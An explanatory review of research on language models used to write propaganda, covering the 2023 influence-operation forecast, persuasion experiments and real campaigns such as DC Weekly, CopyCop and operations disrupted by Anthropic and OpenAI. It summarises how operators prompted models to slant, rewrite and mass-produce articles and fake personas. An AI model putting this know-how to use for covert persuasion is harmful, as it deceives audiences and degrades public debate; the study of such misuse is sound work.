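# Language models as propaganda generators: misuse risk and evidence

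## What is propagandistic misuse, and what did researchers expect from it?

Propagandistic misuse is the deliberate use of a language model, a program that generates text, to write propaganda. The term comes from a 2023 survey by researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but the concern is slightly older. In 2021, a year after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of what such a model could do for people who run deceptive political campaigns. CSET concluded that it might save them much of the work of writing and might also widen their reach.

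Covert campaigns need a steady supply of posts, comments and articles attributed to invented people, and until recently humans had to write them all. Language models that can do this work raise three separate questions: whether they can write persuasive text, whether propagandists gain anything by using them, and whether readers change their minds. A yes to one does not settle the others, since a campaign can save money on writers without persuading any voters.

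### Language models and refusal

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of those steps:

P(w) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The model learns these probabilities from a huge amount of human writing, mostly from the internet. The procedure does not favour true sentences over false ones, or harmless ones over harmful ones.

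A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. In *Trustworthy LLMs*, the ByteDance survey, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to repeat the phrase "Show more love" ten times. GPT-3 carried on as if the request were part of a workout plan, while ChatGPT, OpenAI's later chatbot, repeated the phrase. The difference comes from alignment training, which is further training on example answers and human preferences that makes a model follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Usually, people first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. If the examples and rankings favour turning down a certain kind of request,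 the model learns to refuse it. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI called davinci, had no alignment training.

### Propaganda, disinformation and influence operations

Propaganda is content made to move an audience towards a political aim. It may be false, misleading or true; *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes propaganda's method as cherry-picking facts and playing on emotion. Disinformation is a narrower term for false information that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation is false information whatever the intent, though some writers restrict the word to honest mistakes. In Claire Wardle's scheme, which the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) summarises, a story can start as disinformation and become misinformation once people who believe it pass it on.

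An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does, usually by hiding who is behind it. When propagandists use a language model to write their text, the only deception may be about who wrote it.

Definitions of propaganda vary. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) quotes a joint declaration by international free-expression officials that uses "propaganda" to mean statements showing "a reckless disregard for verifiable information", which would exclude a factually accurate campaign. People looking only for lies would also miss such a campaign. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this problem in interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India about uses of AI around the 2024 elections. The fact-checkers and officials among them had expected deepfakes, meaning convincing fabrications of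 candidates and events, but saw relatively few. Indian creators of political content mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk. In Taiwan, the people fighting propaganda saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain narratives look more common than they were.

### Where Liu and colleagues put the category

The ByteDance survey groups the requirements for a trustworthy model into seven categories: reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, social norms, and robustness. These are divided into 29 sub-categories. Resistance to misuse has four, all involving a user who sets out to do harm: propagandistic misuse, cyberattacks, social engineering and the leaking of copyrighted content.

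Liu and colleagues give three scenarios for the propaganda category, each with an example from GPT-3. The first is smearing a person. They asked for made-up bad stories about Michael Jackson and got a list that began with an arrest for shoplifting. The second is advocating terrorism. GPT-3 answered a request for a post recruiting people to ISIS with an appeal to glory, pride and brotherhood. The third is extreme and harmful political propaganda. Asked to argue for abolishing Social Security, the American state pension system, GPT-3 answered that the system was inefficient, left retired people short of money and spent too much on administration.

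Propagandistic misuse differs from ordinary error in intent. When ChatGPT gave 1684 as the year Luxembourg passed to the Austrian Habsburgs (it was 1713), nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, and the survey classes such mistakes as reliability problems. The distinction between propaganda and social engineering is less clear. Liu and colleagues say that social engineering manipulates a specific individual, often for money or a password and usually by impersonating someone the victim knows, whereas propaganda usually targets celebrities, events or ideas and can have any motive. But this comparison uses "target" in two senses, for the person who reads a phishing email and for the person a smear is about. They also list fake online content and the manipulation of social networks as social engineering, although influence operations routinely use both.

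The larger difficulty is that the definition depends on a malicious user, but a model receives only the request. Of the three examples, only the Michael Jackson request asks for falsehood. The ISIS post need not contain a false statement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It is dangerous because it makes a murderous cause attractive. An argument for abolishing Social Security is lawful political speech that a student debater might need, and calling it extreme is itself a political judgement. The same request would be misuse if it came from someone running five hundred fake pensioner accounts on Facebook, but the text could be identical. This is a problem for the survey's proposed remedy, alignment training that teaches models to refuse such requests or answer them with balanced facts.

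### The 2023 forecast

Defining misuse by the campaign rather than the text avoids some of this trouble. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) defined influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience, regardless of whether the message is true or who sends it. An essay against Social Security would count if it were attributed to an invented pensioner, but not if it appeared under its author's own name. This definition excludes open propaganda, including much of what Daepp and colleagues later heard about in India.

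The report was a collaboration between CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms. They held a two-day workshop in October 2021 with 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy, and published the report in January 2023. The report was not presented as the participants' view, and it included a warning that several of its authors worked for AI developers. Its predictions are grouped by actors, behaviour and content, a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François.

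Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists, and automation to give an edge to firms that sell influence campaigns. Those firms made access to language models particularly hard to control, since many look like ordinary marketing agencies and have ordinary reasons to want a model. The barrier to entry was already low. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell them from comments by real people.

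The saving is simple to work out. Suppose a writer earns *w* an hour and produces *H* posts in that time, so that *n* posts cost *n* × *w* / *H*. Now let a model write the drafts while the same worker reviews *R* of them an hour and keeps a share *p*. This is one form of human-machine teaming, in which a person edits the model's prompt, selects from its output, or both. To end up with *n* usable posts the campaign needs *n* / *p* drafts, at a cost of (*n* / *p*) × (*w* / *R* + *c*), where *c* is the price of generating one draft. With a public model *c* can be close to nothing, and the machine then wins whenever

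*R* / *H* > 1 / *p*

If one draft in five is usable, the worker saves time by using the model as long as they can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is not hard. This assumes that writing is what limits the campaign. A post also counts as a success here once it is fit to publish, whether or not anybody believes it.

Goldstein and colleagues expected the lower cost to change how propagandists behave. Campaigns could grow, test messages on one platform before moving them to another, or write a separate article for every combination of age, region and party. They also foresaw chatbots that would argue with people one at a time. There was already some evidence that machine text could pass as human-written in political settings. In one field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by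 students. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and at indistinguishable rates on others.

Researchers expected propaganda messages to become more persuasive and harder to detect, mainly because models would help propagandists avoid the mistakes that gave them away. Foreign operators misuse idioms and paste the same sentence into hundreds of accounts. The Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran as a front, was exposed after an editor at another publication noticed that its fictitious journalists were plagiarising one another. A later Russian operation hired real freelancers instead, and some of them looked into their employer and exposed it. A language model writes new text each time, and using one avoids the risk that hired writers will investigate their employer.

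Goldstein and colleagues were confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, and much less sure how, or how much. They named five unknowns:

- which abilities relevant to influence would emerge as a by-product of well-intentioned research
- whether models built or adapted for propaganda would beat general-purpose ones
- whether many actors would invest heavily in language models
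- whether governments or industries would develop norms against using them for propaganda
- when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public

The last of these was partly resolved by the time the report was published. The report's survey of the situation in 2022 listed no free online tool for generating state-of-the-art text at scale, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT that November, and it reached 100 million users within two months.

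Researchers were also cautious about propaganda's effects. Clicks and shares are poor measures of persuasion, and one study they cited found that contact with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had no substantial effect on the political attitudes of American Twitter users in late 2017. Some operations aim to distract rather than persuade, and large amounts of mediocre text may be enough for that.

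### Four places to intervene

To influence people with a language model, a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and readers who can be swayed. Goldstein and colleagues looked for countermeasures that target each of these requirements.

At the first stage, model construction, developers could train models to stick more closely to facts. This would reduce accidental falsehoods, but most successful influence operations build on something true, and an accurate model can still mislead through which facts it includes and how it presents them. Its propaganda might even be more effective, because its claims would survive fact-checking.

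A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more direct control over misuse, because it can vet customers, cap their output and cut off abusers. Competition weakens this control, since every provider has a commercial reason to be less strict than its rivals. A propagandist needs only one lax provider, or an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run or retrain it without supervision. By September 2022, one open-weight model, BLOOM, was already about the size of GPT-3.

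Platforms could make propaganda harder to spread by requiring proof that a human is behind each account, such as a live video or a periodic test. This would disrupt fully automated accounts, but a well-funded operation can cheaply hire people to pass the checks, and an account that has passed may look more trustworthy than before. The requirement would also harm users who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

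Media literacy campaigns target the last stage, belief formation, and some evidence suggests that they help people tell real news from fake. But lessons in spotting troll accounts go out of date as models stop making the mistakes that gave those accounts away. People who learn that any stranger online may be a bot also have an excuse to ignore whoever disagrees with them, and propagandists often want to create this kind of general distrust.

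Goldstein and colleagues examined possible measures and found none that was at once technically feasible, institutionally practical, highly effective and free of serious side effects. They concluded that no reasonable set of mitigations would fully prevent the use of language models in influence operations, though a combination might make an important difference. Even good policies covering most models would not stop a determined state from building its own.

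These were all predictions. When the report came out, Elias Groll wrote in CyberScoop's *Researchers: Large language models will revolutionize digital propaganda campaigns* that there was no evidence that anyone had used large language models in an influence operation. The closest example was a stunt from the previous year, in which an AI researcher retrained a public model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 new posts there, mostly without users noticing. Josh Goldstein, the report's first author, told CyberScoop that it was critical to avoid "threat inflation", since a tool could be useful to propagandists even if not every operation that used it had a big effect. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) notes that researchers have since documented real campaigns that use language models.

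## Does machine-written propaganda change what readers believe?

The 2023 forecast had little direct evidence on persuasion. Earlier experiments, including the one with state legislators, had measured only whether machine-written text seemed credible or got a reply. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* by comparing a model's propaganda with articles from real covert campaigns. They ran the survey in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and published the experiment in PNAS Nexus in February 2024.

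### The PNAS Nexus experiment

The researchers began with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert, probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. They summarized each article's main claim in a one-sentence thesis statement. One was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. The other four concerned sanctions and American conduct in Syria. Several of the six are false or debatable.

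They then had GPT-3 davinci write about the same topics. Davinci had not been trained to follow instructions, so they gave it examples. Each prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, as models of style and structure, and one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point. GPT-3 then wrote a new title and article following the same pattern. The researchers kept three outputs for each topic, 18 in all, and threw out only those that were much too short or too long.

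The researchers recruited respondents through the survey company Lucid. They excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 American adults. Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements, chosen at random, without reading anything about them. These ratings served as the control. The respondent then read one article on each of the two remaining topics, either an original or a GPT-3 version, and rated those two statements. The main measure was the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed.

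| What respondents read | Agreed with the thesis | Rise over no article | Share of the originals' effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 100% |
| GPT-3, all outputs | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 83% |
| GPT-3, off-message outputs removed | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and best of three outputs | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 123% |

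GPT-3 articles written with no human help raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, 83% of the original articles' 23.0-point effect. Without an article, 75.6% of respondents did not agree. The originals persuaded about 30% of that group (23.0 / 75.6), and GPT-3's articles about 25%. These are net figures, so anyone an article put off cancels out someone it won over. The effects were similar across parties, demographic groups and news habits.

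The last three rows simulate human-machine teaming. In the first, a person read all 18 outputs and removed the two that never made the intended claim. The remaining gap with the originals was then no longer statistically significant. Those two articles had lowered the average by 2.1 points, so they must have scored about 19 points below the other articles on their topics and had almost no effect. GPT-3's shortfall came largely from articles that didn't make the intended claim, which a propagandist can catch with a quick read.

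For the edited prompts, the researchers gave GPT-3 their own thesis statement instead of an excerpt and corrected the English in the example articles, as a fluent speaker working for a foreign campaign might. The resulting articles scored one point below the originals, a difference within the margin of error.

The last row is weaker evidence. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in a newsletter review also called *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, pointed out that it is circular. If you test several articles and keep the ones that scored highest, the average has to go up. The originals had no such advantage, since there was only one per topic. Some of the increase will also be luck. Each respondent read two articles, so if the researchers divided respondents evenly among 42 articles (six originals and 18 from each kind of prompt), each article had about 390 readers. With samples that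 small, the best of three equally good articles would look about 2 points better than it was. Most of the 6.3-point gain from choosing the top scorers probably reflects real differences in quality, but to be sure of getting it, a propagandist would have to test drafts on the target audience first.

### Agreement in a survey

Stafford praised the study's rigour and was 90% sure that he would get the same numbers if he repeated it, but he doubted that they showed persuasion. People in the control condition answered without having read anything. The others read a text claiming that something was true and were then asked whether it was true. Someone with no stake in the matter might reasonably agree just because they had been told so. Researchers call this a demand effect, in which participants give the answer that seems to be expected of them.

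A demand effect would do more damage to some of the findings than others. Suppose it added *d* points to agreement after any article, whoever wrote it. The difference between GPT-3 and the originals would still be 3.9 points, but GPT-3's share of the originals' true effect would be

(19.1 − *d*) / (23.0 − *d*)

If *d* were 10, the share would fall from 83% to 70%, and GPT-3's true effect would be only 9.1 points. So the experiment is better evidence that GPT-3 came close to matching human propagandists than that either changed many readers' minds.

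The choice of topics also matters, because few Americans are likely to have had firm views on subjects such as Saudi funding for a border wall. A respondent who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counted as much as one who gave up a firm belief. The researchers also scored the five possible answers from 0 to 100, in steps of 25. If GPT-3's 19.1-point increase in agreement had come entirely from people moving one step from neutral, the average score would have risen by less than 5 points. The overall pattern was similar on both measures, but this difference in size is a reason not to compare the 19.1 points with average shifts reported in other studies.

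Respondents also had to read the article. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's view that people must first receive a message and then accept it. Surveys of this kind measure acceptance among people who are certain to receive the message. If one in a hundred members of a target audience read the GPT-3 article and it worked on them as well as it did in the survey, agreement across the whole audience would rise by 0.19 points. Outside a survey, those readers would also see other accounts of the same events, and time would pass before anyone asked their opinion.

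Goldstein and colleagues decided what each original article's main point was, gave that point to GPT-3, and used it to score the results. If they had misread an original, the test would have been biased towards GPT-3. To guard against this, they also asked readers whether each article was trustworthy, written to report facts, well written, and by a native English speaker. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on all four measures. The researchers admitted that this may not be a very high bar, since only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy and 52.4% thought them well written. These checks make a bias towards GPT-3 less likely, but they don't address demand effects or forced reading.

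The researchers also argued that their estimates might be a lower bound, because newer models would write at least as well as GPT-3 and a real campaign could show people many articles that tell the same story in different words, instead of just one. But their claim was about how models compare with human propagandists. Better models could overtake human writers even if any one article still had little effect outside a survey.

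### Repeating a message in different words

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the second reason in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. Psychologists have long known that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before. Posting the same text from many accounts exploits this, but readers may notice the duplication and become suspicious. Paraphrasing the text might avoid that.

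Researchers collected copy-pasted tweets from two American disinformation campaigns of 2020, one claiming that the presidential election had been stolen and the other that elites had planned the Covid-19 pandemic. They had ChatGPT reword the tweets, which increased the variety of vocabulary by 44% and mostly preserved the meaning. In mid-2024, 1,200 Americans, divided into three groups, read feeds of posts. In two groups, seven out of ten posts repeated a campaign's message, either word for word or in paraphrase. The third group saw neither kind of repetition.

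Neither kind of post had a significant overall effect on belief. Paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29) and had almost no effect on belief in the campaign's broader story. The increase was larger among Republicans than Democrats, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and the result was barely significant (*P* = 0.046).

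The paraphrases made people think that slightly more of the public believed the broad story, an effect similar to what people fighting propaganda in Taiwan had described to Daepp and colleagues. Word-for-word copies did not produce a significant increase, but the difference between the two methods was not significant either, so these results don't show that paraphrasing works better. Copies also made people less willing to share a post, while the paraphrases had no clear effect on sharing.

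These effects are much smaller than the 23-point effect of the Iranian and Russian articles. Dash and colleagues tested short posts instead of articles, and by 2024 most Americans had heard the stolen-election claim and made up their minds about it. Average belief in the exact claims was only about 2.5 out of 6. The researchers thought their design might have hidden some of the effect of repetition, and that exposure over weeks could have more effect than exposure in a single sitting. But their experiment gives little support to the idea that many machine-written messages must be more persuasive than one.

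### Why conversations are a different test

In a September 2024 policy brief, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues called for research on newer models and on systems that hold a dialogue, and much of the later work has studied dialogue. The largest comparison of models with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or a model, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

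The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary people recruited online moved it 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved opinion less than the models even though they had chosen the topics, were paid to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, Claude and canvassers from a fundraising firm each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%.

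The models' advantage appears to come from writing more and faster than people, which suggests that AI propaganda has not gone from nearly matching humans, as in the GPT-3 results, to beating the best of them. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching disappeared. These conversations had as many turns as before, but the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

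An article leaves a model much less room to outdo human writers through length or speed. The propaganda articles in the PNAS Nexus experiment were about as long as one reply from an unrestricted model, and the human writers had as much space as GPT-3 and no time limit. The difference between humans and models is smaller for single messages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists an experiment with 25,982 people in which single messages on policy issues moved opinion 9 points when a model wrote them and 8 when humans did.

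It is less clear whether interaction itself makes messages more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared a single generic message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive exchanges. All three changed attitudes, but the study found no evidence that tailoring or interaction added much. Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that the shifts were about 2.5 to 4 points. But a meta-analysis of seven earlier studies, summarised by Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found that format was one of the main reasons results varied, along with the model and the topic. Both findings could be right if conversation helps mainly by keeping people engaged long enough to receive more information.

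People may also resist persuasion less when they believe they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. A covert operation would lose this advantage, since its chatbots would usually have to pass as human.

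False claims can also persuade people in conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, so it can matter a great deal that the readers in the GPT-3 experiment heard only one side. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that people were largely unable to tell them apart.

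### How long it lasts and whether people act

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some real persuasion must have taken place, since politeness towards a researcher probably wouldn't last for months. But a survey taken immediately afterwards would have overstated the models' lasting effect about sevenfold. Nobody has published a comparable follow-up for the PNAS Nexus articles, so it is unknown how much of their 19- or 23-point effect would have lasted.

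Agreement is also a poor predictor of action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and other colleagues had models try to win support for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. The conversations increased signing by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects. A propagandist who wants people to vote, protest or stay at home therefore cannot assume that the article with the highest agreement score will work best.

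Elections are a harder test of persuasion than obscure policy questions because voters already have strong preferences. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an election experiment in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of television-era campaign advertising measured in 2016 and 2020, but it depended on people spending that long with the chatbot.

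### Persuasion that people have not signed up for

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion without a captive audience. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

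Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into a political argument.

The 1-point result reflects both how often the policy came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have had more effect, but users might also have noticed or stopped using it. The experiment did not test fake news sites or networks of invented people, whose operators can bring up a topic as often as they like. Those operators still have to get people to read what they post, whereas the researchers in the PNAS Nexus experiment arranged for participants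 to read the material.

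## What have propagandists gained from using language models?

The best measurement of what a propagandist gains from a language model comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and published under the names of invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. The site had begun using a language model three months earlier, and *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after that change. An interview study by Daepp and colleagues has the same title.

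### DC Weekly before and after the switch

The researchers downloaded nearly everything DC Weekly had posted and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, they could trace every article to one of a few other websites, chiefly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. DC Weekly had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with its own. From that day the wording was new, but many stories had the same facts, quotations and images as an article published elsewhere on the same day.

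One article from the first day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News. Other articles contained the model's comments on its instructions, such as that one article took a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO, and that another favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, and it gave 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses by the tax authorities. Davinci, the model in the PNAS Nexus experiment, could not reliably follow instructions like these, so DC Weekly was probably using a later model.

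After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months. Wack and colleagues compared against those months because output had fallen sharply in the two months just before the switch, and they did not want to count a recovery as a benefit of AI. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump at the moment of a change. It showed a significant jump, though the slump could have made it look bigger.

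Neither comparison isolates the effect of the model. The study covers one site that switched to AI once, and it includes no similar site that carried on without AI. New money or new staff could explain both the adoption of the model and the extra articles, and a reorganisation might also produce a slump followed by a surge. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes.

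They also tried to measure whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article entirely on one topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as an article divides more evenly among more topics. Average entropy rose 55%, from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, though Wack and colleagues call this almost twice as high. With natural logarithms, an article on two topics has an entropy of 0.29 if the split is about 92 to 8, and 0.45 if it is about 83 to 17.

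This is an odd measure of a site's breadth, because it averages the entropy of single articles. A site with one article on each of 28 topics would score zero if every article kept to its subject. Better evidence comes from a separate program that scored each article's subject matter. Between June and October, the average score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have wanted this mix, or it may have resulted from their new sources.

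The researchers tested persuasion by surveying 880 American adults, using 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. Ten articles are a small sample of each period, and respondents may have agreed only because they had just read the claim, as in the PNAS Nexus experiment. Still, the older articles were stolen from professional partisan outlets, so the study compared the model's rewrites with the work of experienced writers.

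### What the model replaced

Nobody outside the operation knows what DC Weekly cost to run, but simple arithmetic suggests that cheaper writing did not cause its extra output. A model saves labour only if checking all its drafts, including the unusable ones, takes less time than producing the same number of usable articles without it. Suppose a worker can check 20 drafts an hour. If that worker would otherwise write one original article an hour, the model saves money once more than 5% of its drafts are usable. But it saves nothing if the worker could instead copy and paste 20 articles an hour, even if every draft is usable.

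DC Weekly copied and pasted articles before it used a language model, so a likelier explanation for the increase in its output is that the model widened the range of articles it could use. A site that only copies needs articles that are already in the right language and have the slant it wants. With a model, DC Weekly could add the slant to a mainstream American report or translate an article from Russian state media. Automatic scoring may also have helped it choose articles faster.

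Wack and colleagues think these rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a working newsroom. The operators placed more than a dozen carefully constructed false stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, among the articles, and these stories probably mattered more to the operation. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

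### Articles that nobody checked

Propagandists can save even more by not reading what the model writes. *Propaganda Forensics* analyses 2,646 French articles from 84 sites belonging to CopyCop, a network that spreads stories for a pro-Russian operation called Storm-1516. On 50 of the sites, the researchers found instructions or other stray output from a model. One article included the model's report on how well it had followed a ten-point checklist. The checklist required it to leave out any mention of other media, condemn President Macron and President Zelensky, and write positively about Vladimir Putin.

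The researchers flagged 238 articles with leaks of this kind, or 9% of the total. The figure is approximate because they used another language model to find the leaks and did not test it against human readers. The operators seem not to have checked the drafts. But if the other 91% were fit to publish, the model would have been worth using even with a worker checking every draft, as long as checking was about 10% faster than writing.

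This carelessness has weakened a 2023 prediction that models would make campaigns harder to detect. After DC Weekly began rewording articles, searching for a sentence no longer turned up the original, but leaked instructions then exposed the site more plainly than copying had. CopyCop also recycled its own text. Nearly 10% of its articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the mainstream French press. On average, 11% of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the mainstream articles. The slant could also be clumsy. An article about thefts of expensive bicycles accused Macron's government of ignoring the problem and so making a critical economic situation worse.

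Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, also found that AI had not brought the more sophisticated campaigns researchers expected, which could deceive audiences, especially around elections. Campaigns have become faster and larger, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call the output "AI slop" in the report's subtitle.

### How far the 2026 operations spread

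In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda campaigns, but whether those campaigns influence the public remains in question.

Investigators often measure how far propaganda spreads with the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Its six categories describe reach, regardless of whether anyone believes the content. In Category 1, content stays within one community on one platform. OpenAI describes Category 2 as activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked it up or shared it widely. Category 3 content gets into several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 content crosses into other media, such as newspapers or radio. Category 5 means that prominent people have amplified the content, and Category 6 means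 that it has led to a policy response or a call for violence.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described nine influence operations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). In October, OpenAI described two more in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*.

| Operation | Main uses of the model | Reported by | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan marketer | Batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous | Anthropic | 1 |
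| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | 2 |
| Istanbul technology firm, targeting Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Anthropic | 2 |
| Iranian opposition network | Posts, and chats in the name of a real activist | Anthropic | 2 |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | Anthropic | 3 |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | Invented news for video streams | Anthropic | 3 |
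| Operation linked to UAE officials | Dossiers, reports and testimony for the UN | Anthropic | 3 |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Anthropic | 4 |
| Staff of Russian state media | Articles and broadcast captions | Anthropic | Not rated |
| Iranian network of fake journalists | Polished articles and pitches to editors | OpenAI | 4 |
| Russian front think tank | Internal reports, some forgeries | OpenAI | 5 |

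Output and reach had little to do with each other. The French agency, LKM Company, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, which would be about five years of work for one writer producing an article an hour. The agency had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and it backed its sites with more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. Yet most of the articles Anthropic found had little visible engagement from real people. The agency also carelessly published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda on its supposedly independent sites within three minutes of one another on one day in September 2025.

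The Russian-speaking operator of the Central African operation used Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily on FM. Investigators from the project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017. The station therefore had listeners long before the operator began using Claude. The operator gained help with office work as much as with text. Claude wrote employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss.

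These cases fit well with the forecast that automation would favour firms selling influence. LKM changed political sides from one audience to the next, and the Kenyan marketer used the same method to promote shops. The Istanbul firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold access to a platform where users could set how many artificial views an account got. One request was for a million views for Malaysia's prime minister. A firm like this can make money without persuading any voters, as long as its customers are satisfied with the numbers on the dashboard.

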